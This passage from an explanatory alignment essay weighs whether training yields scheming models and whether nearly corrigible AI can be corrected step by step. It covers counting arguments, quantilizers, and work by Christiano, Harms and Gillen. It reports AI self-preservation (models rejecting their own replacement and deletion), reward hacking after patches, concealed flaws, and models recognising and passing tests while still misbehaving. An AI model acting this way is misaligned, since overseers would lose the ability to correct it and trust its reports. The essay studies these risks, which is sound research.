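At y = 0, raising z brings a small gain, so the search moves to z = 1. The payoff there is y² + y⁴ + 0.1, which has no dip between y = 0 and y = 2, so once y rises even slightly above 0, the search climbs to y = 2. A large model has billions of variables that might open a similar path, but nobody has shown that any such path leads to scheming.

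The objection also applies only to goals that training builds because they raise reward. A model could pick up a long-term goal by accident and start scheming once it understands its situation. Developers can try to train such goals away before then, but Carlsmith warns that a model trained on huge amounts of text may be close to situational awareness from the start. Now that leading models can often recognise tests, developers may have little time left to do this. If a schemer already earns full reward, no small change raises its reward further, so gradient descent puts little pressure on the model to lose the goal.

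### The nearest goal that earns full reward

Small steps can also support the opposite conclusion. In *Arguments for/against scheming that focus on the path that SGD takes*, a section of the same report, Carlsmith sets out this argument (SGD is stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each gradient from a small batch of examples):

1. When a model becomes situationally aware, its goal probably earns less than the maximum reward.
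2. The model now knows enough to earn more by giving its trainers what they want.
3. Of all the changes that would bring maximum reward, the easiest for gradient descent to make is one that turns the model into a schemer.

*Conclusion:* training turns it into a schemer.

The argument holds only if training searches locally enough to stop at the nearest suitable goal, but not so locally that it cannot reach it. The main support for the third premise is that a huge variety of goals would motivate scheming, so one of them is probably close to the model's existing goals.

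Even if one kind of goal is far more common than another, the nearest goal of that kind may not be much closer. If goals were scattered evenly through a space with k dimensions, having N times as many of one kind would bring the nearest one closer by a factor of about N^(1/k). Having a thousand times as many would halve the distance in ten dimensions but shorten it by only 0.7% in a thousand dimensions. Goals are surely not scattered evenly, though, and Carlsmith has a better reason to expect a schemer nearby, which is that almost any short-term goal has a long-term version right beside it.

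Harmless goals may be just as close to the model's current goal as schemer-like ones, because earlier training has already pushed the model towards what its developers want. Suppose they reward the model for getting gold coins, and it has learned to want round gold things during the episode. It could become a schemer by wanting round gold things for all time, or it could come to want only gold coins, as its developers intended. Both changes look small, and Carlsmith does not think the abundance of schemer-like goals determines which kind of goal training finds.

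There is some evidence that small changes to a trained model's parameters can produce a wide variety of behaviour. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) added small random noise to all the parameters of language models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. In larger models, more of these random changes improved accuracy on a given task. Changes that helped with one task tended to hurt performance on others, so the noise produced specialists rather than generally better models. Gan and Isola also tried thousands of random changes, kept the best 50 of the resulting models and combined their answers by vote. This mostly matched or beat standard reinforcement learning on models of up to 8 billion parameters.

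This makes it more plausible that training could find a very different model nearby. But Gan and Isola measured skill at tasks such as mathematics and programming, and part of the gain came from better formatting of answers. Nobody knows whether models with different goals are as common near a given model as models with different skills.

### Counting the models that fit

A different argument ignores the path altogether. *counting arguments in ai safety* gives the general form: if we draw from a space with many more Xs than Ys, and have no strong reason to expect a Y, we should expect an X. Applied to scheming, it runs:

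1. Training ends with a model that earns high reward.
2. Far more schemers than non-schemers earn high reward, because a schemer can want almost anything in the long term, while a non-schemer must want something closely tied to the reward.
3. Training is about equally likely to end at any of these models.

*Conclusion:* training probably produces a schemer.

This argument requires training to search globally. If training favours models near its starting point, or any other kind of model, the third premise is false and the count is weak evidence about which model training will produce. Carlsmith rejects this strict version in *Arguments for/against scheming that focus on the final properties of the model*, comparing it to predicting where someone will eat by counting restaurants. A town may have ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, but a customer who prefers Mexican food will still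 choose Mexican.

Selection can also overcome an enormous imbalance in the number of goals. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for every goal that is not schemer-like, and each step of gradient descent can halve the number of goals still in play. A hundred steps are then enough to cancel the imbalance, and Carlsmith guesses that a large training run may have more than a million. But if schemers and non-schemers earned exactly the same reward and were equally easy to find, even a million steps would not favour either. Carlsmith hopes that schemers are at a disadvantage because of the extra reasoning they have to do, such as checking whether it is time to defect.

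Carlsmith keeps a "hazy" counting argument, which holds that because there are many ways to become a schemer, the possibility is worth taking seriously until someone explains why training would avoid it. Carlsmith admits that the argument is informal and unprincipled.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024) reject both versions in AI Optimists' *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They point out that the same reasoning predicts neural networks will fail on new data. Of all the functions that fit a set of training images, the vast majority get other images wrong, yet trained networks usually get them right. They see no reason to trust counting about goals, which we can't check, when it fails so badly on images.

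Defenders of the hazy version reply that networks generalise partly because researchers spent years finding methods that work. Someone who had not seen those methods would have been right to worry about overfitting, and nobody has yet found the equivalent methods for scheming. Another possible reply is that Belrose and Pope are counting the wrong things. Many settings of a network's parameters compute the same function, so a fairer count would weight each function by the number of settings that produce it. Good functions might then outweigh bad ones, in which case the success of neural networks would no longer be evidence against counting.

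### Gradient descent compared with random draws

This second reply can be tested on small networks. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues trained a network a million times to tell odd from even digits in MNIST. Each run started from random parameters and stopped when the network classified all 10,000 training images correctly. They recorded how the network labelled 100 test images after each run, then estimated how often each set of labels would come up if they drew parameters at random and kept only the draws that fitted the training images.

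Gradient descent got 1.88% of the test images wrong on average, and the random draws 1.61%. If every labelling had been equally likely, no run would have come close to that accuracy, because there are roughly 10³⁰ ways to put 100 images into two classes and only about one in 10²⁵ of them has three errors or fewer. A few tens of labellings accounted for 90% of the results under both methods, and the two methods' estimated frequencies for these labellings usually agreed to within a factor of ten.

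So random parameters are already strongly biased towards functions that generalise, which supports weighting each function in a count by how many parameter settings produce it. But Mingard and colleagues could not draw random parameters directly, because almost none would fit 10,000 images, so they used an approximation that is exact only for infinitely wide networks. They also identified each function by its labels on 100 images, so two networks that agreed on those images would have counted as the same function even if they differed everywhere else.

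In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) actually drew networks at random. Their guess-and-check method picks every parameter at random between −1 and 1 and starts again until the network classifies all the training images correctly. They used only 2 to 32 training images, from two classes, because a coin-flipping classifier would get 16 images right about once in 65,000 tries and 32 about once in four billion. Their network had over 10,000 parameters, enough that some settings would get every training image right and all 10,000 test images wrong. Among networks with similar training losses, those found by guessing did about as well on the test images as those found by gradient descent. When training losses weren't matched, gradient descent did much better.

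Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the test and traced the tie to poor starting weights. When these are drawn from −1 to 1, the network's scores are so large that the loss and its gradients nearly vanish as soon as the network gets the training images right, so training more or less stops. With 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7, test accuracy with these starting weights was 83.6% for gradient descent and 82.8% for guessing. With standard starting weights, gradient descent reached 96.3%, while guessing stayed about the same. Making the network wider also helped gradient descent but not guessing.

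Training set size can explain why these results differ. With 16 images, many networks fit the training data but generalise badly, so the choice of method matters. With 10,000 images, most randomly drawn networks that fit also generalise well, so gradient descent can improve on them less.

Theory also gives different answers for different networks. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) studied matrix factorization, in which a model reconstructs a table of numbers from a few measurements by multiplying several smaller or larger tables. They proved that guess-and-check becomes no better than ignoring the data as the model gets wider but, in one version of the problem, becomes perfect as the model gets deeper. In their experiments, gradient descent generalised well at every width and depth.

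Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, proved a more favourable result for a standard kind of network. They suppose that a small network, w units wide and d layers deep, explains the data, and draw a larger one, W wide and D deep, at random from all those that fit. Apart from constants and logarithms, its error rate on n examples is at most about:

w · d · W · D / n

For a small network 10 wide and 3 deep and a large one 1,000 wide and 10 deep, the product is 300,000, while the large network has about nine million weights. The bound holds because a small network fits inside a large one in a huge number of ways, so simple explanations take up most of the space. The bound also gets worse in proportion to the width W, so it does not conflict with what Alexander and colleagues found for very wide models.

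This work weakens a counting argument that treats every goal as equally likely much more than one that counts parameter settings. The parameter-counting version favours whatever is simplest to build, but it is unclear whether that is a schemer. A schemer's goal can be very simple because so many goals would motivate scheming, but Carlsmith guesses that the disadvantage of the extra reasoning outweighs this advantage. The experiments cannot settle the question because they compare answers on test inputs, where a schemer would also answer correctly.

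Each of the three arguments would have to give something up if training searched differently from how it assumes:

| Argument | If training searches more widely | If training searches more narrowly |
|---|---|---|
| Small steps cannot build a scheming goal | A half-built goal no longer blocks the way | It survives, but training is also less likely to remove a scheming goal that arose by accident |
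| Training moves to the nearest goal with full reward | Being nearest no longer decides the outcome | Training may stop before it reaches full reward |
| Most models that fit are schemers | It survives only if no kind of model is favoured | The starting point matters, so models are not equally likely |

### Agents that don't look for their highest-rated plan

Suppose training has given an agent roughly the right values, with some errors. Whether the errors cause a disaster may depend on how the agent plans. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, objects to designs in which an agent searches for whatever plan gets the highest rating from an evaluator. If the evaluator estimates how many diamonds a plan will produce, the agent is trying to get a high estimate, and a plan that fools the evaluator serves just as well as one that makes diamonds. Turner's alternative is an agent that wants the diamonds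 themselves:

1. Any evaluator makes mistakes, so the highest-rated of all possible plans is probably one that it overrates.
2. An agent will go looking for that plan only if it is trying to get the highest rating.
3. An agent can be capable without planning like this, because its values also guide which plans it thinks of.

*Conclusion:* an agent with slightly wrong values need not seek out the errors in them.

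People mostly plan by considering a few likely options. Someone choosing a present for a friend thinks of a few things the friend might like. They don't search every possible object for the one that would most strongly strike them as a good present, and they would be alarmed to learn that a drug could make any object seem perfect.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on alignment, expects much more trouble from small errors. In *Edge instantiation* (2016), he argues that the best solution to a problem often lies at an extreme edge of what is possible. An agent that maximizes a reasonable-sounding goal may therefore arrive at a solution its designers would consider bizarre.

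Searching more plans can make an agent overrate the one it picks by a larger margin. Suppose each plan's rating is its true value plus an independent error, and both follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The best-rated of ten plans has an average rating of about 2.2, and half of that is error. The best-rated of a million averages about 6.9, so the agent overrates it by more than 3. The wider search still finds a better plan in this example, because the other half of the rating is true value. But if true value has a limit, or if errors are occasionally enormous, nearly all the increase in rating from searching further is error.

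According to the Arbital article *Nearest unblocked strategy*, when developers forbid a bad plan, the agent is likely to choose the most similar plan that the ban does not cover. Suppose an AI meant to make people happy would do so by drugging them. If its developers ban one drug, the same plan with another drug may now have the highest rating. OpenAI's models did something like this during training when they found a new exploit within days of a patch.

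Turner's argument is a better answer to edge instantiation than to the problem of the nearest unblocked plan. An agent has to search widely to find a strange plan at the edge of what is possible, but the nearest unblocked plan is right next to one it has already considered. Narrow search gives no protection if the agent's values are wrong about ordinary plans, so protecting people here would require an agent that did not want to drug anyone in the first place.

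Critics of Turner also doubt that capable agents will keep searching narrowly. Imitation and habit are not enough for a new problem, so an agent has to compare many plans using its own model of the world. Agents that compare more plans will often do better, which gives developers a commercial reason to build them. Turner can reply that an agent can search widely without looking for its own mistakes. An engineer who tests a million bridge designs still wants one that stands up, and would throw out a design that scored well only because of a bug in the simulator. This seems right if the agent can recognise the bug. But an engineer will run into more bugs by testing a million designs than by testing ten, even without looking for them, and some will be too subtle to notice.

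If capable agents search nearly all plans for the one they rate highest, Turner has to give up the premise that capability does not require such a search, and an agent's values would have to be right about even the strangest plans. If they search narrowly, Yudkowsky has to give up the assumption that agents get near the highest possible rating. Edge instantiation would still be true of the highest-rated plan, but it would not predict what agents do.

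### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed a formal way to limit search, so that safety does not depend on guessing how capable agents will plan. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, uses the example of an AI told to win money on the stock market, with no concern for whether it causes a crash. Taylor's alternative, the quantilizer, starts from a base distribution of plans, such as those a trusted trader might consider. It ranks the plans by expected score, keeps the highest-scoring ones that together make up a fraction q of the base distribution's probability, and picks one of these at random, weighted by its original probability.

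This gives a limit on harm that holds even if nobody knows which plans are harmful. Write γ(a) for the probability of plan a under the base distribution. The quantilizer gives each plan a probability of at most γ(a)/q, since it either drops the plan or divides its probability by q. For any harm c(a) that is never negative, averaging over all plans gives:

expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) · expected harm of the base distribution

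Suppose one in a million of the trader's plans would cause a crash that costs $1 billion, and the others would do no harm. The expected harm is $1,000 per plan. With q = 1%, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most $100,000, and the chance of a crash is at most one in 10,000. If a plan that causes the crash scored highest, an agent that maximised its score would choose it every time.

This lowers the user's score, but not by much at first. If scores follow a normal distribution, the top 10% of plans average about 1.8 standard deviations above the mean, and the top 1% about 2.7. Narrowing the choice from the top 10% to the top 1% therefore raises the average score by about 0.9 standard deviations but makes the limit on harm ten times weaker.

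A quantilizer restricts rare plans much more tightly than a KL penalty does. A model only 0.082 nats from its starting point can give a rare answer 10,000 times as often as before. A quantilizer with q = 1% is 4.6 nats from its base distribution, but it cannot make any plan more than 100 times as likely. Best-of-n sampling has a similar limit. If an agent samples 100 plans and picks the best, it can crash only if at least one of the 100 plans would cause a crash, so the chance of a crash is at most 100 times that of a single sampled plan. Best-of-n sampling is therefore a practical substitute for a quantilizer when nobody can rank every plan.

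The guarantee is only as good as the base distribution. If 1% of the trader's plans were harmful and they all had the highest scores, a quantilizer with q = 1% would pick a harmful plan every time. One of the top plans might also be to write a program that maximises profit without restriction. Competition adds pressure to lower q, because doing so raises the score, and as q approaches zero the quantilizer becomes a maximiser.

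Repeated use also weakens the guarantee, since small chances of a crash add up over many plans. The risk grows faster if the agent quantilizes each step of a plan separately. Each step can then make a harmful choice 100 times as likely, which multiplies to a million times over three steps. A crash that the trader would cause once in a million plans could become certain, even though the agent stayed within its limit at every step. The agent can avoid this by quantilizing whole plans, but then it must either commit to a plan before seeing how the first steps turn out or choose among complete policies that specify what to do in each case.

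## Whether a nearly corrigible AI can be corrected step by step

Quantilizers and KL penalties are only as safe as the starting point they keep an AI close to. Some researchers hope that the starting point can be slightly wrong, because the AI will help people fix the errors. For this to work, the AI would have to be corrigible, meaning that it accepts and supports correction by the people in charge of it.

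Paul Christiano (2017) argues in *Corrigibility* that an AI doesn't have to be perfectly corrigible to be corrected step by step. Most agents would build successors that share their own preferences, so they would pass on any mistakes in those preferences. A corrigible agent would build successors that share its overseer's preferences. It may know these only roughly, but it knows that the overseer would like it to know them better. Agents that start with slightly different mistakes would therefore all move towards the same place, which Christiano calls a "broad basin of attraction". He compares repeatedly redesigning such an AI to walking along the bottom of a ravine rather than along a balance beam.

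If an agent accepts correction only because doing so serves long-term values it shares with its overseer, a slight difference in those values turns the agent and the overseer into opponents. Christiano's agent instead does what the overseer wants now, and the overseer wants to be able to switch it off. He thinks an AI can learn to do this fairly easily, because it doesn't need a detailed model of human values to predict that people don't want their robot to lie to them.

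### Errors that shrink and errors that grow

Christiano's argument is a claim about stability, namely that small errors shrink from one version of an AI to the next. Let e measure how far an AI is from full corrigibility, and suppose that one round of correction, with the AI's help, changes e to:

e × (0.5 + e)

Each correction step roughly halves a tiny error, but the AI's help gets worse as the error grows. The error shrinks only if it starts below 0.5. An error of 0.4 falls to 0.36, then 0.31, then 0.25, and continues towards zero, while an error of 0.6 rises to 0.66, then 0.77, then 0.97.

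Upgrades can also add error. If each upgrade adds 0.05 before the next round of correction, the error of an AI that starts with none settles at about 0.14, measured just after each upgrade. If each upgrade adds 0.07, the error never settles. It rises by less than 0.01 per upgrade between the 10th and 20th, which could easily be mistaken for stability, but it exceeds 0.5 at the 29th and then grows quickly. A single upgrade that added 0.6 would push the error past the threshold immediately.

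Showing that small errors shrink is not enough, because the tendency to correct errors must also be strong enough to handle the changes that new capabilities bring, and must work on every kind of error those changes are likely to cause. Christiano conceded that some small changes would move an agent away from corrigibility, and that developers would need designs whose likely successors avoid those changes. He also set aside whether a trained model would stay reliable in situations unlike its training, and suggested adversarial training as the most plausible solution.

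### A million dimensions

Critics point out that a model may have a million parameters or more, and that a basin has to pull it back from drift in every one of those dimensions. If the basin had a 99.999% chance of doing this in each of a million dimensions, and those chances were independent, the chance that it did so in all of them would be about 1 in 22,000.

Defenders reply that the claims aren't independent. A marble in a bowl rolls back whichever way someone pushes it, because gravity returns it from every side, and a wish to do what the overseer wants could work similarly. The critics' arithmetic would also imply that no dangerous AI could stay dangerous as it changed. Training and self-modification probably change an AI in relatively few directions.

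The critics' better argument is about what would push the AI toward full corrigibility. Gradient descent can lower a model's loss in every dimension because it measures the loss, but nobody knows how to measure corrigibility. The AI would therefore have to monitor its own corrigibility, and a change to the AI might damage that monitoring or alter its idea of what corrigibility means.

Some flaws are easy to correct. If an AI follows instructions only when people ask politely, they can politely ask it to follow all instructions. But suppose an AI learns how much its overseer loves a close friend, starts to care about the friend too, and decides to obey unless the overseer turns against that friend. It may refuse to give up this exception, and may hide it. The number of ways an AI can depart from corrigibility is little evidence by itself that correction will fail, but one kind of departure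 that nothing corrects is enough to cause trouble if upgrades tend to push the AI that way.

*The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (Hao and Ho, 2026) suggests that such directions exist. Hao and Ho trained copies of five open models on short dialogues about what the word "I" refers to, such as the model's parameters, its running process or its goal. The dialogues expressed no wishes or values. Copies that learned to identify with their parameters became 45 percentage points more likely to reject a plan to replace and delete them. Copies that identified with their running process became 52 points more likely to reject a plan to end it. But when a plan affected something that the copies did not identify with, rejections fell in 14 of 20 comparisons.

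Hao and Ho also gave the models control over a successor. Christiano would hope the successor shares its overseer's preferences. But copies that identified with something that can exist in several places at once, such as their parameters or their goal, tended to build the successor as a continuation of themselves. Each copy had trained on only 1,200 seemingly harmless dialogues. However, the models chose among written options in imagined situations and might act differently with a real successor.

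### Corrigibility as the only goal

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, proposed a stricter version in 2024 called Corrigibility As Singular Target, or CAST. The AI's only goal would be to empower the people in charge of it, without manipulating them, and to help them fix its flaws. Harms argued that any second goal would give the AI a reason to resist change. Suppose an AI is corrigible only because people prefer it that way, and it overrates happiness. It may hide that flaw because, by its mistaken standard, a correction would make future people less happy.

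Under Harms's plan, developers would first train the AI to behave corrigibly in a controlled laboratory. They would then introduce new situations gradually, look for the simplest ones in which it misbehaves, and add those to its training. Later the AI would help find these situations. A corrigible AI would help its owners do terrible things if they insisted, so the plan needs owners who are wise and benevolent.

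Harms saw from the start that there might be no basin of attraction around corrigibility. Learning to be competent involves learning to protect oneself from interference, which could push a model away from corrigibility as it becomes more capable.

In 2025 Harms published a list of flaws in the proposal. The most dramatic was in its formal definition of empowerment, which rewarded the AI for a gap between two imagined outcomes. In the first, a person's actions express values that are not their own, and in the second they express the person's real values. The AI could widen the gap by making the second outcome terrible. Since people's actions normally reflect their real values, an AI that maximised the gap would normally ruin the world. Harms advised discarding the formula.

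The second flaw concerns the word "near". Two AIs may be almost equally corrigible but have completely different parameters. Small adjustments might therefore never perfect an AI that rarely resists correction, and its developers might have to switch to a new architecture. A change that large could take the AI out of the basin, if there is one.

Harms still considers corrigibility a better target than human values as a whole, but now expects testing to stop revealing flaws long before an AI is fully corrigible. According to Robert Wilbin's summary of an interview with Harms, essentially no empirical work has followed the proposal to target corrigibility.

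### When testing runs out of errors to find

Harms took this last point partly from Jeremy Gillen, an alignment researcher who sets it out in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (Gillen, 2025). Developers improve a system by finding a problem, understanding it and fixing it. Once they have fixed every problem their tests can reveal, they can't use those tests to find the remaining errors, which appear only when circumstances change a great deal.

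Gillen compares this to building a new kind of cargo ship and testing it only on a lake. The tests soon reveal leaks and poor handling, which are easy to fix. But the customer needs the ship to survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. To promise that, the builders need a theory of waves, rust and human error, and must strengthen the ship against stresses the lake never produced.

An AI's corrigibility would be severely tested in a laboratory where the system is very capable and has already helped run ten large research projects. By then it has redesigned parts of itself, learned from experience and thought hard about why it does what it does. Gillen uses human psychology to suggest what might go wrong. People can have a desire that they don't notice until they can satisfy it. They can drop a habit of good behaviour once they examine it. Someone who defers to an imagined mentor only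 when the mentor seems to know more will stop deferring after learning enough.

Gillen argues that machine learning makes the problem worse because the easiest fix is to train on examples of the bad behaviour. The behaviour disappears, but nobody knows whether the training removed its cause or taught the model to pass the test. A nearly corrigible AI would want to help, but would also have to guess how it will change. Gillen concludes that this way of building advanced AI is "near guaranteed to fail". The only good outcome Gillen foresees is that engineers realise how poorly they can find and fix problems, pause development, and work on designs they can understand.

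That confidence seems too high. When a commenter asked why the AI would have a hidden flaw at all, Gillen replied that training leaves too much undetermined, and called this a generalisation of Carlsmith's counting argument. Like other counting arguments, it doesn't establish how often training produces a flawed design, even if many such designs could pass every test.

### Replies to Gillen

Developers could test and retrain the AI gradually throughout the change, instead of waiting for a crisis. Gillen answers that an AI that is by then a better researcher than any human could recognise the tests and pass them. Leading models can often recognise tests already. Retraining might also hide a problem without fixing it. When people patched Go programs against one attack, the programs repeatedly lost to the next.

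The AI might also notice a problem while it is still willing to report it. Gillen accepts that this could happen during gradual changes, such as the AI coming to know more than its overseer, but expects many changes to be sudden. Someone who realises that a habit works against them usually stops endorsing it at once. A commenter replied that people often keep a habit long after realising this, and tend to lose religious faith in stages. Gillen agreed that the comparison with faith was decent and that overseers could sometimes catch the process in time. This is probably the most promising reply, because it requires only some warning before the AI stops cooperating.

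Developers could get that warning by reading the AI's written reasoning. Gillen doubts that this reasoning would show a desire the AI has not yet discovered, and thinks a capable model could consider the consequences of writing a thought down before doing so. Developers who saw ambiguous signs of trouble would probably retrain the model until the signs went away, and then trust the model more.

Another reply is that every error caught still improves the odds. Gillen agrees, but thinks the benefit soon levels off and that developers should decide whether to continue based on the risk that remains. Gillen estimates that risk by imagining flaws that would pass every test, and admits that this method could overestimate or underestimate it.

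Shipbuilders can also speed up wear. One commenter suggested leaving bolts in seawater warm enough to cause ten years' worth of corrosion in a month, then testing their strength. This is a good answer for ships because engineers know that salt water corrodes bolts. To run a similar test, AI developers would first have to know which experiences make an AI less corrigible.

### Evidence from repeated correction

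In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment closest to Gillen's claim. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 to write insecure code, which also makes models misbehave on unrelated questions, and then tried to repair them with up to 10,000 examples of good behaviour. The repaired models could pass the standard tests and still misbehave when a prompt resembled the bad training data, for instance by asking for the answer as Python code.

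Mixing good and bad training data had a similar effect. When 20% of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave bad answers to less than 0.4% of ordinary questions, but to 22.3% of the same questions with the coding prompt.

This is good evidence that a model can pass its tests after a repair that fixed only part of the problem. The repairs were still useful, because Dubiński and colleagues found that they reduced misbehaviour even on the prompts that still triggered it. They found those prompts by considering what the bad data looked like, so they relied on some knowledge of the cause. The models also had no part in their own repair, whereas Christiano's argument depends on the AI's help.

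*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) offers a little of the theory that Gillen asks for, though far from enough to predict what goals an AI will have after ten research projects. Its method uses the training data to predict misalignment before anyone trains the model, and does significantly better than chance.

Evidence from a series of upgrades would be more informative. Developers could plant several flaws in a model, tell one team about some of them, and have a second team keep tests for the rest secret. Christiano's view would gain support if the model reported the other flaws itself, or if fixing the known flaws also removed the hidden ones, and this continued as the model became more capable. Gillen's view would gain support if failures fell to zero on the known tests but not on the secret ones, or if each large upgrade brought failures nobody had predicted.

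The baseline that developers compare each new version with also matters. *SAHOO* (2026), a method for monitoring AI systems that improve themselves, measures drift from the first model, so that small steps can't add up to a large change unnoticed. In the example with upgrades of 0.07, this would show that the error had more than quadrupled by the 20th upgrade, although no recent step looked alarming. But developers can track only the errors they know how to measure. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists as an open question whether alignment persists over long sequences of updates.

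### Whether human values have a basin too

Even perfect correction only moves an AI towards what its overseers want, and they may want the wrong things. For example, they may put too much weight on a current ideology or choose advisers who flatter them. Wei Dai argues in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (2022) that a corrigible AI is therefore safe only if people and AI together tend to correct mistakes in human values as well. But if human values do have a broad basin, an AI that tries to learn those values directly could also start with errors and improve. Corrigibility would then lose much of the advantage that Christiano claimed for it.

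One commenter guessed that the basin is wide in some directions and thin in others, and that people would stay inside it if they reasoned carefully enough. Dai doubts they will be that careful, given how few people study the question. Another commenter defended corrigibility because it leaves people free to change their minds later, whereas an AI that acts on its best guess about their values might make that guess permanent. Dai replied that overseers who don't want to hear arguments against their beliefs could make their mistakes permanent with a corrigible AI too. With an AI that had learned human values, people could at least inspect what it had learned, and might notice that those values were not safe to act on.
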